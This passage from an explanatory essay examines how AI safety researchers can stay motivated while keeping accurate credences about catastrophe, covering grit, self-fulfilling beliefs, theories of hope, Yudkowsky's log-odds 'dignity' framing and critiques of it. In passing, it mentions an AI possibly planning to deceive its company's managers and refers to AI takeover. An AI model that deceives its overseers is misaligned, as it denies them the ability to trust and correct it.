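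She should still use bad news to change how she works, and keep track of it even while her overall prediction stays the same. If an onlooker's estimate of her chances falls steadily from 65% to 45%, hers might stay at 65% for most of that time and then drop to 45% all at once. Her higher threshold also makes her slower to respond to good news, which gives her some protection against overconfidence. The threshold applies only to new evidence, so an adult who has never run a mile in under ten minutes, despite many attempts, can't make it reasonable to expect a career as a world-class runner by committing to one.

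Not everyone should reason this way. Morton and Paul suggest that people in severe poverty may do better to stay sensitive to signs of failure. If a student with little money perseveres with a course and fails it, he may lose his funding and have to leave college, while a richer student would just retake it.

The account depends on the evidence sometimes supporting more than one credence, since otherwise practical goals have no choice of thresholds to settle. Morton and Paul also work out their view for outright beliefs and leave the details for credences open, although forecasters have to give credences. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that their view has trouble reconciling a person's reasoning before she commits with her reasoning afterwards. For example, an exam result that would have put the student off physics before she committed to it doesn't put her off afterwards, though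 physics has become no easier.

A lag like this departs much less from the evidence than believing whatever keeps you working. The student accepts bad news later than an onlooker would, but does accept it, and can still tell other people what an onlooker would conclude.

### Believing that you will do something hard

Berislav Marušić goes further in his 2015 book *Evidence and Agency*. As Morton and Paul describe his view, someone who sincerely resolves to do something that is up to him ought to believe he will do it, even if there is substantial evidence that he won't. Many people who resolve to run a marathon never reach the start. A runner can treat this as a reason to train properly or not to take up the goal. But once he has resolved to run, he shouldn't use it to predict that he will fail. He settles whether he will run by considering whether to, much as you settle whether you will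 have soup by deciding to order it.

Marušić counts an action as up to us if we won't fail at it as long as we keep trying. Morton and Paul think this definition excludes nearly every case in which we need grit. A strong student with full funding may be admitted to a doctoral programme that many people fail to finish. She doesn't yet know whether continued effort will be enough, and each unexpected obstacle is evidence about that. She can therefore be wholly committed and still unsure that she will succeed.

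Marušić's view is more plausible for efforts than for results. If you have resolved to spend tomorrow morning writing, it would be strange to give yourself a 40% chance of doing it because that is how often you managed it last year, since you could just sit down and write. Your editor, though, might reasonably use the 40%. It would be equally strange to resolve that a publisher will accept the book and believe it for that reason.

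### When believing changes the chance

What James's climber and the persistent student believe affects their chances of success. If we know how the chance depends on the credence, we can work out which credences are accurate.

Suppose a project's chance of success is 0.2 + 0.5c, where c is its author's credence that it will succeed. The chance would range from 20% if she had no confidence to 70% if she had complete confidence. Her credence is accurate if it equals the chance that results from holding it. Solving c = 0.2 + 0.5c gives c = 0.4, which is the only such credence, or fixed point.

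If her credence is 0.8, her chance rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but she is still overconfident by 20 points. She also can't keep the gain if she keeps checking. She would notice that her chance is 0.6 and lower her credence to match, which would lower her chance to 0.5. Repeating this would lower it to 0.45, and so on towards 0.4.

Now suppose that humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI is 0.1 + 0.0001c, where c is one researcher's credence that humanity will survive. The accurate credence is about 0.10001. If her credence is 0.8 instead, the chance becomes 0.10008.

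| Credence held | Project's chance of success | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10001 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.10004 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.10008 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.10010 |

In other cases several credences are accurate. Suppose a project's author hardly tries if her credence in success is below 0.3, and so has a 0.1 chance. Above 0.6 she tries as hard as she can and has a 0.8 chance. Between those credences her chance rises linearly. The fixed points are then 0.1, 0.45 and 0.8, and the middle one is unstable. If she starts at 0.46, her chance is about 0.47, so she revises upwards, and repeated revisions take her to 0.8. If she starts at 0.44, they take her down to 0.1.

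In this case she would be right whether she believed 0.8 or 0.1. Evidence about how hard the project is can't settle which to believe, because the curve is already based on it. So an evidentialist who cares about accuracy has no reason to object if she chooses 0.8 because she would rather succeed. Maguire and Woods think practical considerations decide between equally accurate credences in cases like this. The climber's case may be one of these, if confidence would get him across and doubt would make him fall.

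But she needs good evidence about how her chance of success depends on her confidence. If her chance is 0.2 + 0.5c, where c is her credence that she will succeed, then a credence of 0.8 gives her a chance of only 0.6, and she is overconfident. Morton and Paul doubt that self-fulfilling beliefs do much to sustain grit, because believing that you will succeed is rarely enough to make it true.

Two different credences can both be accurate only if the chance of the outcome rises by as much as the credence does from one to the other. For the author to be accurate at both 0.1 and 0.8, 70 points of extra confidence must raise the chance by 70 points. For the researcher who thinks about humanity's survival, the same extra confidence raises it by 0.007 points. A belief with so little effect can't have two accurate values far apart, however the chance varies between them.

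### Which beliefs about AI the argument can reach

The argument works best for a researcher's beliefs about her own perseverance. Whether she will still be working on AI safety in five years depends a great deal on her, and expecting to quit may well make her quit. She can reasonably believe she will stay, even though many of her colleagues have left.

This view has less force for a researcher's belief that her research will succeed. Suppose she is testing a method for detecting deception in AI systems. There is a 0.3 chance that the method can work at all, and if it can, a 0.5 chance that she will get it working. Her chance of success is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. Confidence might raise the 0.5, but even if it rose to 1, her chance of success would be only 0.3. Any credence above that is too high, because her determination has no effect on whether the method can work. She can apply Morton and Paul's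 higher threshold to her progress, but she is in much the same position as an onlooker when judging whether the method is sound.

The researcher has almost no influence over whether humanity survives. A pragmatist could object that even a tiny improvement is worth having when so many lives are at stake. In the example above, believing that the probability of survival is 0.8 raises humanity's chance by 0.00007, or about 560,000 expected lives among eight billion people. That is a serious argument if nothing else changes. But the researcher also uses her credence to decide what to work on and what to tell officials. If her confidence matters as much as the example assumes, her choice of project probably matters more, and she will choose badly if she thinks survival is eight times as likely as it is.

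The head of a leading AI company has far more influence over humanity's chance of survival, so his belief might change that chance, but it might lower it. Suppose that the more confident he is that humanity will survive, the less safety testing he pays for, so that the chance of survival is 0.9 − 0.3c, where c is his credence that humanity will survive. His accurate credence is then about 0.69. If he persuades himself that survival is certain, the chance falls to 0.6.

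## The view that hope does not need optimism

Optimism is a poor way for AI company heads and most researchers to stay motivated. A company head who persuades himself that humanity is certain to survive may make survival less likely, and most researchers' confidence hardly affects the outcome. Many philosophers think hope would serve them better, because people can hope for things they don't expect to happen. The critic Terry Eagleton used the idea as the title of his 2015 book, *Hope Without Optimism*.

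### Desire plus possibility

Most recent discussion starts from the standard account of hope, on which hoping for something means wanting it and believing it possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) quotes J. P. Day's 1969 version, in which the hoper must think the outcome has "some degree of probability, however small". A patient with a 2% chance of recovery can therefore hope to recover without being optimistic.

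On the standard account, people can hope for an outcome without raising their credence in it. Someone with a p(doom) of 99% can hope that humanity survives, provided they want it to and don't think it impossible. But these conditions are so easy to meet that people who have given up seem to meet them too.

*The Focus Theory of Hope* (Chignell 2022) illustrates the problem with an example that the philosopher Luc Bovens took from the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. Andy and Red share a prison cell. They have an equally strong desire to escape, and they agree that escape is possible but unlikely. Andy hopes to escape and Red despairs, but the standard account implies that they should be in the same state of mind.

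Andy and Red have the same desire and credence, so something else must keep Andy going. Philosophers disagree about what it is, and some of their answers are safer than others for someone who wants to keep an accurate credence.

### What hope adds

Bovens thinks the missing element is mental imaging, or spending time picturing the outcome. In *Imaginative Hope*, Huber (2024) retells Bovens's story of Sophie, who arrives late at a party and asks the host whether he had been hoping she would come. The host had believed she might come, and he was glad to have her there. But Bovens says he hadn't hoped for it unless he had spent some time thinking about it beforehand.

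Picturing a future doesn't commit anyone to a probability, so someone who hopes in Bovens's sense can keep the same credence, though it may not stay the same over time. Arthur Schopenhauer complained that hope makes what we wish for seem probable, and a person who pictures her success every evening may gradually come to expect it. Bovens's account also has trouble with the case of the prisoners, because Red could lie awake picturing his freedom and feel worse for it.

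In Philip Pettit's view, people with substantial hope act as if the outcome they want will happen, or has a good chance of happening, whether or not they believe it. Cautious people similarly act as if the outcome they fear will happen. Suppose a researcher gives her method for detecting deception in AI systems a 10% chance of working, but acts as if the chance were 60%. She still reports 10% to her funder, which avoids much of the harm that raising her credence would do.

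Someone who hopes in Pettit's sense may believe the chance of success is 10% but make decisions as if it were 60%. If she only works longer hours, she loses little. If she also drops a backup method that she should have kept given a 10% chance, she makes the same mistake as someone who believed 60%. Pettit's hope therefore keeps her credence at 10% but doesn't always prevent bad choices.

Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually see themselves as acting on inflated odds. They take the odds as they are and consider them good enough to try. According to Stonestreet's review of her book *How We Hope*, Martin begins with two cancer patients, Alan and Bess. Both want a cure equally, and both have joined an early trial of a drug that they know has less than a 1% chance of curing them. The hope of being in that 1% keeps Bess going, while Alan dwells on how slim his chances are.

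Martin (2013), in *How We Hope*, holds that hoping means treating certain feelings, plans and imaginings as justified. Bess and Alan could give their doctor the same estimate of the chance of a cure, below 1%. Bess thinks that chance is high enough to permit hopeful plans, and she takes her desire for a cure as a reason to make them.

Martin's account suits a researcher with a low credence, because whether a chance is good enough depends on what she wants to do with it. Bess's chance may justify sitting through the infusions and daydreaming about next summer, but not booking a non-refundable holiday. Similarly, a 3% chance that humanity survives may justify a research career but be far too low to justify telling a government that it can relax.

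Critics think Martin makes hope too reflective, because people sometimes have hopes that they don't regard as justified. Bovens describes a Formula 1 spectator who is horrified to notice himself moving to a seat near the sharp bend, evidently hoping to see a crash.

Chignell proposes that hope includes a disposition to focus on the outcome as possible. Andy thinks, "It's just a one-in-a-million chance, but it's possible!" Red thinks, "It's possible, but it's just a one-in-a-million chance!" The improbability of escape stands out more in Red's mind, so in Chignell's terms it has "swamped" the possibility. Andy can still be aware of the improbability and have bad days, as long as he ordinarily sees escape mainly as something that could happen.

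This account also explains why people have some control over their hopes. Chignell imagines Sadie, who was born with a desire to hurt certain people and can't get rid of it. She can't help knowing that she could hurt a woman named Vickie. It still makes sense to tell Sadie not to hope to do it, because she can often turn her mind to something else, or to how wrong it would be. Likewise, a researcher can't choose to believe that the risk is 5%, but she may be able to choose how much time she spends thinking about the other possibility.

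Ariel Meirav's proposal is harder to reconcile with an independent credence. He thinks hope depends on how we regard the outside factor that will settle the matter, such as nature, fate or God. We hope if we regard it as good and despair if we don't. One objection is that people hope to win lotteries, where the result is pure luck. For AI, the outside factor might be the people who run the leading companies. Whether they are good is evidence about how things will go, so a researcher who thinks better of them in order to hope will probably lower her p(doom) too.

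### Versions written for people who expect catastrophe

Several writers in AI safety circles have tried to separate mood from credence without relying on any philosophical theory of hope. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, has described an internal "grim-o-meter" that many people try to keep matched to the state of the world. They turn it up a little when they might fail a class, and again when they hear of an earthquake. Soares thinks this is a terrible plan because the meter has perhaps seven settings, or twelve at best, and in a world of billions of people it would always be at the maximum.

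He suggests setting it by the immediate task, becoming grimmer when the task requires hard work and less grim when there is a chance to rest. Someone can face the worst things in the world, feel resolve, and then enjoy a picnic. The alignment researcher Alex Turner makes a similar point when he remarks that feelings are not beliefs, and neither of them asks anyone to revise a probability.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, the LessWrong essay that treats belief, action, attention and feeling as separate questions, is much stricter about attention. Its writer suspects that someone who believes in doom but arranges never to think about it is hardly better off than someone who doesn't believe in it. The essay accepts only two legitimate ways of changing a painful feeling, making one's beliefs truer and changing the world. It rejects shifting one's attention if that makes one worse at dealing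 with the problem. Keeping a gratitude journal is probably fine because it puts good things alongside the bad ones, whereas addictive video games tend to push the bad ones out of mind.

The essay's advice not to fight grief and fear draws heavily on acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings. The writer finds that these feelings can coexist with a good meal or an afternoon with a child, and that they often recede. The writer also points out that people who lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire wouldn't burn the remaining thousand.

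This is not optimism, and on Chignell's account it may not be hope either. The writer has resolved to look steadily at doom, and expects to look at it too much. Such a person probably focuses more on the improbability of survival than on its possibility, as Red does. Yet the writer keeps working, partly because giving up would feel worse. The writer also doubts that a good person would retire to the countryside at this point. So some people may be able to keep working without hope or optimism.

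Other people may have less self-control than they think. In a footnote, the writer recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan if they emotionally give it less than a 70% chance. The writer isn't sure where the claim appeared, and the essay offers no evidence for the figure. The writer worries that colleagues who say "3%" feel that success is much more likely than that, and are cheering themselves up with the thought that there's still a chance.

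If that is right, a person could report an honest credence and still act on a wishful one. One way to check is to look at her plans. Someone who gives her project a 3% chance of success should have thought about what she will do if it fails, and should be able to name something that would make her stop. If neither is true, she probably isn't acting on the 3% estimate.

### Whether hope biases the evidence

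Even if hoping doesn't directly change a person's credence, it steers her attention, so she can start with the right credence and end up with the wrong one. Schopenhauer thought hope often makes it impossible to grasp things that matter. Chignell's account is particularly open to this objection because he defines hope partly by what stands out in a person's mind.

Suppose a researcher gives her method a 20% chance of being sound. Each experiment on it has a 60% chance of a good result if the method is sound and a 30% chance if it isn't. Colleagues have published ten independent experiments, four with good results and six with bad ones. Each good result doubles the odds that the method is sound, and each bad one multiplies them by 4/7. After all ten results, her credence should fall to about 12%.

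But because she is hopeful, she is drawn to good news, and she reads all four good results and only two of the bad ones. Even if she updates perfectly on each paper she reads, her credence rises to about 57%. She could truthfully say that she followed her evidence, since she never decided to believe anything for the sake of morale. She could correct the error by remembering that she skipped four papers because they looked discouraging and counting them as bad results, but people who skip papers for that reason often don't keep count.

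The same thing happens in reverse to a researcher who has despaired. If he reads all six bad results and only one of the good ones, his credence drops to about 2%. Despair is therefore no safer than hope for someone who wants to be accurate, and neither is a resolution to keep dwelling on doom. One commenter on *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* thought the writer's approach sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, and suggested spending one to five minutes privately making the best case that p(doom) is close to zero.

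Hope can also uncover evidence. Chignell says that people who hope tend to look out for ways to get what they want. Andy spends months digging behind the toilet while Red watches, and a prisoner has to dig to find out what the wall is made of. Similarly, a researcher who focuses on the possibility that her method could work will probably try more variants than one who focuses on how unlikely that is, and each variant tests the method.

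A researcher needs hope when she is looking for things to try, but it distorts her judgment when she evaluates the results. A hopeful researcher can keep these two tasks apart more easily than an optimistic one. For Chignell, hope is only a disposition and allows exceptions, so she can spend a day concentrating on everything wrong with her method and still count as hopeful. She can also choose which papers to read before she knows their results, or ask a colleague with no stake in the method to choose them. An optimist can take the same precautions, but she has less reason to think she needs them.

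### Hope at very low odds

Philosophers disagree about whether an outcome can be too unlikely to hope for. Carl-Johan Palmqvist thinks that a one-in-a-million escape isn't a live enough possibility for Andy to hope for, and changes the odds in the example to one in twenty. Chignell replies that people surely hope for things less likely than that. Others, including Darrel Moellendorf and Katie Stockdale, allow that we can hope at such odds but think hope is rational only if the outcome has some minimum probability.

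A bigger worry is that hope at such odds may be idle, since hoping for an outcome a person can do nothing to bring about won't make it any likelier. Bovens answers that such hope can still be worth having. Picturing a good outcome is pleasant and can teach us what we want. It is also part of loving people, since someone who never thought about a friend's recovery could hardly claim to love her. This is a good answer for a parent who thinks about her daughter's future and has no influence over AI. For a researcher, who has some influence, the question is whether hope leads her to use it well.

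Hope may lead people to make bad choices. Chignell says it is usually foolish to focus heavily on the possibility of a hugely unlikely outcome, because we then tend to ignore likelier outcomes and neglect precautions. For example, a beginner who fervently hopes to get down an expert ski slope may end up paralysed. Chignell makes an exception when there is good reason for such hope, and thinks that very ill patients might benefit greatly from fervently hoping to survive.

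Moellendorf adds that all hope has opportunity costs. Suppose the researcher's project has a 2% chance of producing something useful, and she could move to one with a 6% chance and the same benefits. She knows her project has only a 2% chance, and says so, but she spends her time thinking about how it might succeed and never works out the other project's chance. A fixed date each year for comparing her project with the alternatives would help her, because she would get the comparison right if she made it. It would be less help to an optimist who believed the project had a 20% chance, because the optimist would already make the comparison but get it wrong.

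In *Hope and Reasons*, Moellendorf concludes that hope is permissible only if we have adequate reasons for it, and that it may be good without being required. If he is right, colleagues who tell a discouraged researcher that she ought to hope are going too far, though they can still point out reasons for hope she has overlooked.

Friedrich Nietzsche thought hope "the worst of all evils because it prolongs the torments of man". His remark fits the researcher who stays in a lost project for ten years because it might still work. She would find it easier to leave if her hope weren't tied to that project. The French philosopher Gabriel Marcel distinguished hoping that a particular thing will happen from hope in general. An invalid who hopes to be well by a certain date risks despair if the date passes and he is still ill. If he realises that all isn't necessarily lost even without a cure, he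 has a hope that can survive the bad news. (Marcel thought that this kind of hope depends on faith in God.)

Jonathan Lear goes further in his 2006 book *Radical Hope*, which considers the Crow nation after the move to reservations made their traditional way of life impossible. In such a catastrophe, people may lose the terms in which they understood a good life. They can still hope that something good will emerge, even if they don't yet have words for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a challenge to the assumption that people facing injustice always have some specific hope available.

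Lear's hope has no definite object, so it is hard to refute but gives little guidance about what to do next. It could help a researcher stay in the field and look for a new plan after abandoning every plan she believed in. It also depends on somebody surviving to find the new way of living, so it offers much less to people who expect everyone to die than to people who expect humanity to lose control of its future but live on.

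## The view that the goal should change when the odds are poor

A researcher who thinks humanity will probably not survive may find it hard to work toward survival, even if she hopes for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that she keep her pessimistic credence and aim instead at something she can make progress on. He made this proposal in a LessWrong post on 1 April 2022, which announced that MIRI had adopted a new "Death With Dignity" strategy.

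### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He placed humanity at the bottom of the "logistic success curve", an S-shaped curve that is almost flat where success is very unlikely. Doubling the chances of survival there would take them "from 0% to 0%", which is hard to get excited about. So he suggested helping humanity to die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In base 2, doubling the odds adds one bit, however small the chance is.

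One of Yudkowsky's examples was Chris Olah's research into what goes on inside neural networks. Yudkowsky expected this research, at best, to let somebody warn a company's managers that their AI might be planning to deceive them, and he expected the managers to go ahead anyway. He still thought it more dignified for humanity to die after such a warning than without one. He answered "Don't be ridiculous" to the question of whether dignity means giving up a hopeless battle, because giving up wouldn't raise the log odds of survival.

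*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why someone might change her goal rather than her psychology or her beliefs. People who think that nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, even when some action would help a little. They could change their psychology, which would be ideal but is very hard. They could persuade themselves that some plan will probably work. Or they could replace the goal "humanity survives this century" with "my actions increase the log odds that it does". According to the post, changing the goal does less damage than changing a belief, because beliefs are connected by inference. Someone who talks herself into thinking that alignment is easy will also make worse predictions about AI companies and new models. A changed goal can mislead her only when the action that best serves it differs from the one that best serves the old goal.

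The post's date left readers unsure how much of it Yudkowsky meant. It ends by asking whether it is all an April Fool's joke, and answers "Why, of course!" Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, said in a comment approved by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that only the title and that last answer were jokes, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. Yudkowsky had already talked of "trying to die with more dignity" in a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021.

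Bensinger took the "0%" loosely, to mean a chance so low that humanity could make a lot of progress and still be below 10%. He said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion. Most of MIRI's research leaders thought humanity's chances were very low, but MIRI had not made despair a policy and didn't require anyone to agree. In a survey Bensinger ran about a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who responded put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

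### What log odds measure

Paul Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked the idea of valuing work by log odds. In his hypothetical example, he puts the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%, and researchers then solve a problem both consider incredibly important. Christiano's estimate might fall to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%.

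Christiano's estimate has fallen ten times as far as Yudkowsky's in percentage points. But Yudkowsky's odds of survival have gone from 1:99 to 2:98, a gain of about 1.0 bits, and Christiano's from 80:20 to 90:10, a gain of about 1.2 bits. They nearly agree on how much the discovery helped, but disagree about how much trouble humanity was in beforehand.

The same one-bit gain looks very different depending on where someone starts:

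| Chance of survival before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Another commenter compared alignment to opening a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 gives about 3.3 bits of information, because it rules out nine of the ten possibilities. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials needs about 6.6 more bits, and someone who thinks it has ten needs about 30. They can agree on how much the first digit helps while disagreeing about whether they will ever open the lock.

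Someone replying to Christiano gave a simple model in which this agreement is exact. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research exceeds some threshold. Nobody knows what the quality will turn out to be, but it follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one. If *m* is the middle of the distribution, *T* the threshold and *s* a measure of spread, then

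log odds of survival = (*m* − *T*) / *s*

A project that raises *m* by one unit adds 1/*s* to the log odds, whatever the value of *T*. (The log odds use natural logarithms, and dividing by about 0.69 converts them to bits.)

For example, suppose the spread is such that 10 units of quality are worth one bit. An optimist thinks the threshold is 20 units below *m*, and so puts the odds of survival at 4 to 1, or 80%. A pessimist thinks it is 70 units above, and so puts them at 1 to 128, or 0.8%. If a research programme raises *m* by 10 units, the optimist's estimate rises to 89% and the pessimist's to 1.5%, a gain of one bit for each.

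The exact agreement depends on the logistic curve. With a normal distribution, a project that adds about 0.8 bits for someone who starts at 80% adds about 1.1 bits for someone who starts at 1%, so the two still roughly agree.

A bigger problem is that people often disagree about whether a project raises *m* at all. In the November 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said that almost everybody in the field was "bouncing off the real hard problems" and doing work that would predictably be useless on a superintelligent AI. He would credit many alignment papers with close to zero bits, while their authors would claim some. Christiano's example avoids this disagreement by assuming a discovery that both sides consider important. Another commenter doubted that the arithmetic had helped much in practice, because he hadn't seen anyone argue about the chance of success rigorously enough to need it.

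### Why maximising log odds goes wrong

A researcher choosing between projects whose effects are certain will pick the same one whether she maximises log odds or probability, because the project that raises one most also raises the other most. The two goals can conflict when she is uncertain what a project will do.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example in which maximising expected log odds makes extinction more likely. Option A leads, with equal probability, to a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, and option B leads to a 0.5% chance for certain. Option A is better, because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. In log odds, however, 0.1% is −9.96 bits and 1% is −6.63 bits, which average −8.30, while 0.5% is −7.64 bits, so anyone who maximises expected log odds will choose B.

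The commenter called this objective incoherent because it breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under uncertainty. Under those axioms, only the overall chance of each outcome matters, but under this objective it also matters when the researcher learns the odds. If she treats option A as a single 0.55% chance, it scores −7.50 bits and beats B. If she first learns which of the two chances is real, A's average score is −8.30 bits and A loses to B.

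This would also give her a reason to avoid evidence, which is a bad result for a proposal meant to keep people honest about the odds. Suppose she thinks the chance of survival is 0.55%, and an experiment would reveal whether it is 0.1% or 1%. She would lose an average of 0.8 bits by running the experiment, even if it harmed nobody, so she would prefer not to run it.

Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a guide for short-term play, and that over the long term people should play for probability. He compared the situation to gambling with a limited bankroll. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly make a bet with a 51% chance of doubling his stake and a 49% chance of losing it. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but after ten rounds he has only about a 0.1% chance of having any money left. If he expects many more chances to bet, he does better by staking a small fraction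 each time. Similarly, Yudkowsky thinks that when humanity's chances are low, people should look for gains that add up, provided they expect more such gains later and don't expect any single project to raise the probability of success by a large amount.

Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, and ten projects each add one bit, which doubles the odds of survival. The first raises the chance by 0.1 percentage points and the last by about 17, taking it to roughly 51%. But the first project matters as much as the last, because removing either one would leave the final chance at about 34%. A researcher on the first project who looked only at its 0.1 points would badly underrate her work if the other nine projects were also going to happen.

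The gains may not come, though. The commenter who raised the incoherence objection pointed out that anyone who expects a series of gains should already have included them in her credence. If the researcher were sure all ten projects would succeed, she should already say 51%, so if she says 0.1%, she can give at most about a 1 in 500 chance to all ten succeeding. Yudkowsky expected only a handful of projects to add a few more bits before everyone died.

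The commenter still thought that log odds could be a useful heuristic, like the partial scores that programmers use when training software to play a game. Programmers may reward the software for every level it clears or key it picks up, although they want it to finish the game. The partial scores help because software that has never finished the game can't learn from a score of zero.

Log odds can also steer people towards the wrong problems if they are unsure how bad things are. Suppose a researcher gives 90% to a hard world, where humanity's chance is 0.1%, and 10% to an easier world, where it is 50%. One project would add a bit in the hard world and do nothing in the easier one, and another would do the reverse. The first is worth 0.9 expected bits and the second only 0.1. But the first raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.09 percentage points, and the second by about 1.7.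 If she wants humanity to survive, she should choose the second project by a wide margin, even though she thinks the easier world is unlikely. (She has to keep remembering that it is unlikely. Yudkowsky's post warns at length about people who plan on one convenient assumption after another until their plans no longer fit the real world.)

Counting bits is a good way to compare contributions to a shared effort, and it lets people with different estimates talk about the same project. When the choice involves a gamble, a test or uncertainty about how hard alignment is, the person choosing should go back to probabilities.

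### "Play to your outs"

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts that the aim is to maximise log odds but thinks "dying with dignity" is a depressing name for it. When he searched for the phrase, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. He prefers "play to your outs", an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. A player who is far behind should work out which draws would save her and play as though one of them is coming, rather than try to lose by less.

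Ladish says he has the same strategy as Yudkowsky and differs only in mindset. He compares his mindset to that of a Magic player who knows she will probably lose but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over. He thinks people can have this kind of hope while being honest about the odds.

He also denies that his approach means betting on one unlikely scheme. People may have to spend most of their time looking for outs, such as new alignment methods or ways to slow the race between AI companies. If success requires several things to go right, someone can reasonably work on one of them while thinking the others probably won't happen.

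The main objection, in the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, is that Magic players know what is in their decks, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. A person who plays to the outs she can think of may ruin others she hasn't noticed. Suppose she knows of only one plan, a reckless one with a 2% chance of saving humanity, and assumes that nothing else can work. But ways out she hasn't thought of add up to a 5% chance, and her plan would wreck half of them. She thinks she has raised the chance of survival from zero to 2%, but she has lowered it from 5% to about 4.5%.

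Ladish answered that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that playing to your outs doesn't justify bad plans. His critic replied that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so even a few people misreading the advice could do great harm. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo. The example isn't very reassuring, since the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

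Another commenter thought the idea wouldn't work for large groups. A hundred people without shared leadership, each playing to different outs, might often work against one another. "Dignity" works better here because it suggests caution, and it may also be easier to judge. One defender of Yudkowsky's framing said that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified when they can't tell which makes extinction less likely, since both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero. If that is true, asking about dignity gives them a way to choose, but they will confidently choose badly if their sense of dignity doesn't track what helps.

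The evidence on whether Yudkowsky's framing motivates people is anecdotal. One reader of his post said it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, and another guessed that most people who joined the field in the following year did so mainly because of it. A computer science student at MIT wrote that the post had put two of three friends off working on AI. Ladish reported speaking to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. Bensinger advised trying different attitudes and keeping whichever works, which seems sensible as long as the choice doesn't affect one's credence.

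### The locked vault

Alex Turner objects that aiming at dignity makes people worse at finding plans. He assumes for the sake of argument that Yudkowsky is right about the odds, and imagines that your mother is starving inside a professionally built vault. You are not a burglar, and you will probably not open the door in time. Someone advises you to look for dignified plans, such as ones that would work if the door had been badly installed, and not to get your hopes up.

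Turner says that looking for a dignified plan is different from looking for a plan that rescues your mother. You can look for a rescue plan while remembering that you will probably fail, and he thinks doing so would also lead you to better dignified plans. He quotes Yudkowsky's earlier essay "Trying to Try", which warns that someone who only wants to do the best they can with the available resources will easily convince themselves that the first plan they thought of does that.

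The objection is that people may stop looking for better projects too soon. If every bit counts as an achievement, a researcher may settle for a project worth half a bit when another month of thought would have found one worth two. A perfect maximiser wouldn't settle, but the case for changing the goal depends on people not being perfect maximisers.

Turner's alternative is to search only for plans that actually win, but a pessimist may not know of any. She could then get stuck, or talk herself into believing that some plan will win. She might also neglect partial contributions. Someone who has failed to open the vault could still write down the combinations he tried so that the next person doesn't repeat them. He gets credit for this if we count bits, but may not if we search only for plans that win.

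Turner does recommend building research organisations and training people now, even without a promising method, so that they are ready if one appears. He also criticised Yudkowsky for having little advice for newcomers. Yudkowsky likewise wants people to be ready for a "miracle", meaning that something turns out better than his model of the problem predicts. The two disagree more about what people should tell themselves while working than about what work they should do.

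### Keeping the original goal

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2023 post "Success without dignity" that the odds are better than Yudkowsky thinks. He gave humanity a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries, though he said this was no reason to relax. If he is right, the odds give people no reason to change the goal. But his view is a forecast, and a researcher who shares Yudkowsky's credence can't adopt it just because it would be more comforting.

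*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* accepts that we are probably doomed and argues that trying to survive is still hugely valuable. "EU" is expected utility, the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability. If humanity survives, it may settle many planets, so even a small increase in its chance of survival is worth about as much as saving one planet's civilisation. The post compares worrying about a fixed amount of doom to worrying about money already spent.

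The argument works without counting future generations. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% saves an expected eight million of the eight billion people now alive. A researcher responsible for a thousandth of that gain saves an expected 8,000 people, far more than most careers achieve.

In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer objects that at some point this becomes the reasoning of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens some vast harm if you refuse. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the harm is large enough, multiplying it by the tiny chance that the threat is real seems to justify paying. Speyer thinks a promise can mislead us in the same way. If our odds are so small that we need logarithms to track them, appealing to a bright future is no better than paying the mugger.

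He also thinks probabilities can get very low before this becomes a problem. The chance of a serious crash on a short car journey is about one in a hundred million, and it still makes sense to wear a seatbelt. The researcher above changes humanity's chance by one in a million, which is a hundred times larger. However, wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, while she is devoting her career to the work. Speyer doubts that the odds are tiny in any case, because so much about AI is unknown. He suspects many people feel as if the chance is zero when it isn't, and offers Yudkowsky's framing as an option for them.

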